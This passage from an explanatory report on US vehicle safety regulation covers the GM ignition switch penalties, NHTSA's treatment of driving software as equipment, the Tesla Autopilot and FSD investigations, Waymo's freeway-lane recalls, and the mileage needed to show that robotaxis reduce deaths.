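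GM then hired the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg to run a compensation fund with looser rules. A claimant had to show that the switch was probably a substantial cause of the crash, and the fund ignored the driver's own mistakes. It accepted 399 of the 4,343 claims it received, including 124 of the 474 death claims, and paid out nearly $600 million.

GM's count works out to one death for every 200,000 recalled cars, and the fund's to one for every 21,000. Neither count is exact. The fund may have accepted some crashes that the switch did not cause, but it could not count people whose families never applied or who sued GM instead. By then, many of the wrecked cars no longer existed and could not be examined.

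### Penalties and the audit

GM paid NHTSA a $35 million civil penalty in May 2014, the maximum then allowed, for reporting the defect late. In September 2015 it agreed to forfeit $900 million in a settlement that suspended a criminal prosecution. It admitted failing to disclose a deadly defect to NHTSA from spring 2012 until February 2014. Prosecutors considered when GM's staff knew of the danger, and they did not have to settle the final number of deaths first. An internal investigation by the lawyer Anton Valukas found incompetence and neglect but no cover-up, and GM dismissed 15 employees.

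The 2015 audit in which the Transportation Department's Inspector General criticized NHTSA's early-warning data also examined the agency's role in the ignition switch case. GM had reported a fatal Cobalt crash to NHTSA under a code meaning that none of the listed components was involved, although a state trooper's report pointed to both the ignition switch and the airbags. The crash was in the database that Congress had ordered after the Firestone recalls, but a search for airbag failures would not have found it.

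## Recalls of driving software at Tesla and Waymo

NHTSA collects a separate report on each serious crash involving a car that can steer itself, so it does not have to rely on broad codes like the one that obscured the Cobalt's ignition switch defect. It has also begun to treat software faults in these cars as defects, sometimes before anyone has died.

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The more advanced Full Self-Driving (FSD) also makes turns and responds to traffic lights. Both are Level 2 systems on the industry's scale of automation, so a human driver must watch the road at all times and remains responsible for the car. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis driven entirely by software, so there is no human driver to blame when a taxi breaks a traffic rule.

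### Software as vehicle equipment

In an enforcement bulletin, NHTSA (2016) stated that software, including updates that owners install later, is motor vehicle equipment, so a fault in it can be a safety-related defect even if no federal standard covers the technology. The bulletin is not binding, but it relies heavily on court decisions such as *Wheels*.

NHTSA applied the *Wheels* rule on foreseeable abuse to drivers who stop paying attention. A system that lets drivers give up control may pose an unreasonable risk if it does not account for a distracted driver having to take over again.

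When engineers know the cause of a fault, NHTSA can find a defect without a record of failures like the one it used against Firestone. Under its bulletin, software is then defective "regardless of whether there have been any actual performance failures." This matters more for software than for tires, because every car running the same version has the same fault.

The bulletin also gives less weight to low frequency when the hazard is severe. It cites a 1977 case about GM carburetors that could start engine fires, in which the D.C. Circuit considered even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries unreasonable.

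NHTSA soon closed its first Autopilot investigation on different grounds. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Closes Investigation into Tesla AutoPilot Crash* (2017), the agency found no defect and reported that Tesla crash rates had fallen by nearly 40 percent after the company introduced Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. This before-and-after comparison can't show whether the drivers who crashed were using the system. It also gives little evidence of whether Autopilot accounted for inattentive drivers, the danger the bulletin had described four months earlier.

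### The crash-reporting order

A standing order that NHTSA first issued in 2021 requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. For driver assistance such as Tesla's, a crash qualifies only if the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The crash must also have killed someone or sent someone to the hospital, set off an air bag, or involved the car hitting a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. NHTSA has dropped an earlier requirement to report crashes whose only serious result was a tow. Consumer Reports criticized that change, saying it deprives regulators of data they need.

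Companies must report the most severe crashes within five days, according to a May 2026 notice in the Federal Register. Operators of driverless vehicles must also report some lesser crashes, including those likely to cause more than $1,000 in damage, by the 15th of the following month, according to Truck Driver News. Partly because of these different rules, raw crash totals for driver-assistance and driverless systems are hard to compare. NHTSA also acknowledges that companies used to report some driver-assistance crashes as driverless ones, and vice versa.

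The order gives the agency information that it lacked about Firestone, but the public sees much less. On August 22, 2026, a Tesla crossed a highway median in Vineland, New Jersey, and killed Phillip Eastman, the driver of an oncoming SUV. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, matched the crash to a partly redacted filing in which Tesla marked its system as "Verified Engaged."

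*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two more deadly collisions, in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added others. Outsiders can count these crashes but can't tell which ones the software caused.

### What NHTSA found about Autopilot

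NHTSA had reopened the question in 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot ran into emergency vehicles at crash scenes. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them as follows.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
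| Car lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Full Self-Driving (Beta) in use | 75 | 1 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA based its finding on the 467 crashes in the first three rows. Thirteen of them were fatal and killed 14 people. The whole file contains more than twice as many fatal crashes, so the count depends on which crashes are included, as it did with the Jeep fire deaths.

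For 109 of the frontal crashes, the engineers could measure how long the hazard had been visible. An attentive driver would have seen it at least five seconds before impact in 59 of those crashes, and more than ten seconds before in 19. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers over 500 feet in five seconds. In 82 percent of 135 incidents with usable data, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing they were paying attention.

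This is strong evidence that the drivers were not watching, but it does not show how much Autopilot contributed. People also hit visible obstacles in ordinary cars, and the file contains no crashes that an attentive Autopilot user avoided. A crash rate would have helped, but NHTSA thought a simple comparison with other makers would mislead because Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically, while most rivals wait for customers to file claims. Even Tesla mostly received data only when an air bag or similar device had gone off, and air bags inflate in 18 percent of crashes that police report.

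NHTSA compared the design of Tesla's Autopilot with competing systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier." Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to adjust the steering, then switched its steering off if they persisted. Competing systems let the driver steer and then resumed. The agency concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on drivers' attention with a system that encouraged them to trust it. The comparison worked because rivals had designed the suspect feature differently, which was not true of the Pinto's fuel tank.

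### The recall and the doubts about it

On December 12, 2023, Tesla filed a recall of every car it had built with Autopilot, about 2.03 million. It acknowledged that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and sent out a software update with more effective warnings. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) links foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry into the remedy on the day it closed the original case. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the same three types since the update, none with a reported injury. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had also sent out other updates that seemed to address the same problems but did not include them in the recall.

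Twenty crashes in a little over four months is fewer than five a month, compared with about 18 a month in the year to August 2023. The lower rate isn't clear evidence of improvement, because the figures aren't equivalent. The earlier one came from a year of reports that engineers had finished sorting, while the later one counts the crashes NHTSA had identified when it opened the inquiry. Some cars would also have received the update late.

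### The Full Self-Driving investigations

NHTSA has since examined several faults in FSD. These three cases show how differently it treats similar-looking totals.

| | Poor visibility | Traffic violations | Smart Summon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | October 2025 | January 2025 |
| Vehicles | 3.2 million | 2.9 million | 2.6 million |
| Incidents | 9 | 58 | 159 |
| Crashes | 9 | 14 | 97 |
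| Deaths | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Latest step | Upgraded, March 2026; new questions, July 2026 | Detailed questions, December 2025 | Closed without a recall, April 2026 |

Smart Summon lets an owner call the car across a parking lot. Electrek reported that it had ten times as many crashes as the visibility case, but that all the incidents involved minor property damage and Tesla had sent out six updates. In July 2026 NHTSA also closed an investigation of Teslas that braked suddenly for no reason. It cited a "low demonstrated hazard", but added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

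The visibility case concerns cars that drive by camera alone. Tesla began removing radar in 2021 and added software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust blinds the cameras and warn the driver. In the nine crashes, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system failed to detect the conditions or gave no warning until just before impact. The one death happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it the following June and began work on an update the next day. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

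Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars is about one in 356,000, far below the rate of one claim per 27,000 tires that was evidence against Firestone. Tesla said limits in its data labeling had kept it from identifying every such crash, so NHTSA suspects under-reporting. The case depends more on how the crashes happened than on their number. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* described the March upgrade to an engineering analysis as the step that typically comes before a recall, though some of these analyses, such as the one on Steeltex tires, have ended without one.

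NHTSA's investigation still covered nine crashes when the agency sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* on July 2, 2026. The agency asked for the miles driven each month with FSD, with Autopilot and by hand, which it would need to calculate a crash rate. It also asked about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us."

NHTSA's investigation of traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self Driving (FSD) began with cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes several incidents at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a fault that investigators could reproduce. The main question is whether drivers had enough warning to intervene. In December 2025, NHTSA also asked how FSD detects signals, signs and lane markings (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025).

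Prosecutors can hold a driver responsible while NHTSA examines the driver-assistance system. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a resident. The driver told deputies that he had been using driver assistance, and NHTSA opened an investigation, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). Local authorities charged him with manslaughter, according to Global News' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). Under *Wheels*, whether a driver was reckless is a separate question from whether the car had a defect, and one crash can involve both.

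### Does the Pinto comparison work?

Commentators have compared the Cybertruck's fires with the Pinto's, and they could easily compare Autopilot with the Pinto too. The Autopilot and Pinto recalls covered similar numbers of vehicles, and NHTSA counted 14 deaths for Autopilot and 27 for the Pinto, or about 7 per million Teslas and 14 per million Pintos.

The comparison doesn't show that Autopilot was half as dangerous as the Pinto, because a Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable whenever the car was on the road, while Autopilot can contribute to a crash only when it is on or has just been on. If owners used Autopilot for a fifth of their driving, its death rate per mile of use would be five times the rate over all their miles. NHTSA's Tesla count also left out crashes that the agency blamed on others, while its Pinto count included people who might have died in any small car.

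Ford saved a few dollars a car by delaying a shield for the Pinto's fuel tank, whereas Tesla could send a software update to two million cars at almost no cost per car. The update may still cost Tesla sales, because frequent warnings make Autopilot less pleasant to use and Tesla sells it partly on convenience.

Firestone is a better comparison than the Pinto on the question of who holds the evidence. In the 1990s the tire maker had hundreds of claims that NHTSA had never seen. Tesla must now report fatal crashes within days of learning of them, but it still holds the mileage figures needed to calculate rates from those reports.

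### Waymo's recalls

Waymo owns its taxis, so its recalls consist mainly of a defect report to NHTSA and a software change, with no customers to notify or repair appointments to arrange. It filed several before 2026, after its cars hit a towed pickup truck, a utility pole, and gates and chains, and after they drove past stopped school buses.

In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, according to Miller (2026) in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. Even after the remedy, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight times from October 1 to November 6. Waymo updated its software on November 6, but within days three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

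California barred the cars from its freeways on November 11, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. On November 19 it filed two more recalls. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that one covered the closed lanes and the other covered intersections where a person directs traffic. The taxis sometimes failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reported that the recalls applied to all 4,488 vehicles and that one recall still had no fix at the end of the month.

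Waymo said the incidents leading to the California ban had caused no collisions or injuries. The 11 known incidents amounted to about one per 400 cars over six weeks, compared with one reported failure per 1,860 wheels in *Wheels*. Nobody had to wait for a death before acting, because a taxi that drives among road workers at freeway speed could clearly kill someone.

Tesla is beginning to face the same kind of scrutiny. On September 3, 2026, it started commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. That day NHTSA opened an audit of how the company had certified the car (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October the agency took up a petition about Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones, listing four incidents and no crashes among an estimated 1,000 vehicles (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

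### A safer fleet can still have a defect

Waymo's overall record is much better than its recalls might suggest. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, Fortune reported in November 2026 in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*. The result depends on how well Waymo matched the human drivers to its cities and roads, but the gap is so large that moderate errors in the comparison would not erase it.

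Suppose that human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over a distance in which the taxis had 180, a reduction of 82 percent. If one software fault caused 20 of the 180, it would be responsible for one in nine of the taxis' injury crashes, but removing it would raise the reduction only to 84 percent. Similarly, the Pinto's fuel tank was unsafe even though the car's death rate from all causes was below the subcompact average.

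The argument for judging the whole system is that the Safety Act exists to reduce deaths and injuries. If regulators took the imaginary fleet off the road until its owner fixed the fault, and human drivers made the same trips, they would prevent 20 crashes from the fault and cause about 840 others. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, but recalls don't cover their mistakes. An agency that reacts to every strange mistake by a machine while accepting familiar human ones could delay a technology that saves lives.

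This is a good argument against grounding a fleet but a weak one against requiring a repair, because the taxis can usually keep running while engineers correct the software, or avoid only the roads where the fault matters, as Waymo's did when the company kept them on city streets. An average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Passengers gain most from a careful robot driver, while road workers and police officers may face a new danger that they did not choose. The 2017 Autopilot decision is also a warning, because NHTSA closed that case while reporting a favorable overall crash figure and later had to reopen it.

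### How many miles would prove that the cars save lives?

Injury crashes are common enough to measure, but deaths are rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many miles a fleet must drive to show that it kills fewer people per mile than human drivers, whose rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

If the true death rate is *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is about e^(−*rn*). To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet must drive so many miles without a death that the chance of doing so at the human rate is no more than 5 percent. This requires *rn* to be about 3, so *n* is about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

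Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, but it needed to do so without a death, and at least two fatal crashes have involved its driverless cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. That September in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another driver then struck and killed the rider.

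| Deaths counted in 270 million miles | Highest plausible rate per 100 million miles (95% confidence) | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.76 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.33 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.87 | 711 million |

Human drivers would average about three deaths over this distance. Two deaths would be a rate a third lower, but human drivers would have two or fewer by chance more than 40 percent of the time. Waymo's mileage is therefore still too low to establish that its cars prevent deaths, though the injury figures make it likely.

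Nothing about either crash suggests that the Waymo was at fault, but leaving both out would require leaving similar crashes out of the human figure, which would lower it. Counting both is also unfair to Waymo, because the national rate counts each death once even when several vehicles were involved. A fairer comparison would use deaths in crashes per vehicle involved, on the same kinds of road. The human rate is also changing. At the 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles that NHTSA estimated for the first half of 2026, the distance Waymo would have to drive without a death rises to 294 million miles.

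The calculation also treats Waymo's software as a single driver that never changes. Many versions of the software drove the 270 million miles, and an update can introduce new mistakes as well as remove old ones. When three taxis drove into the coned-off freeway lanes in November, the update meant to keep them out was days old.
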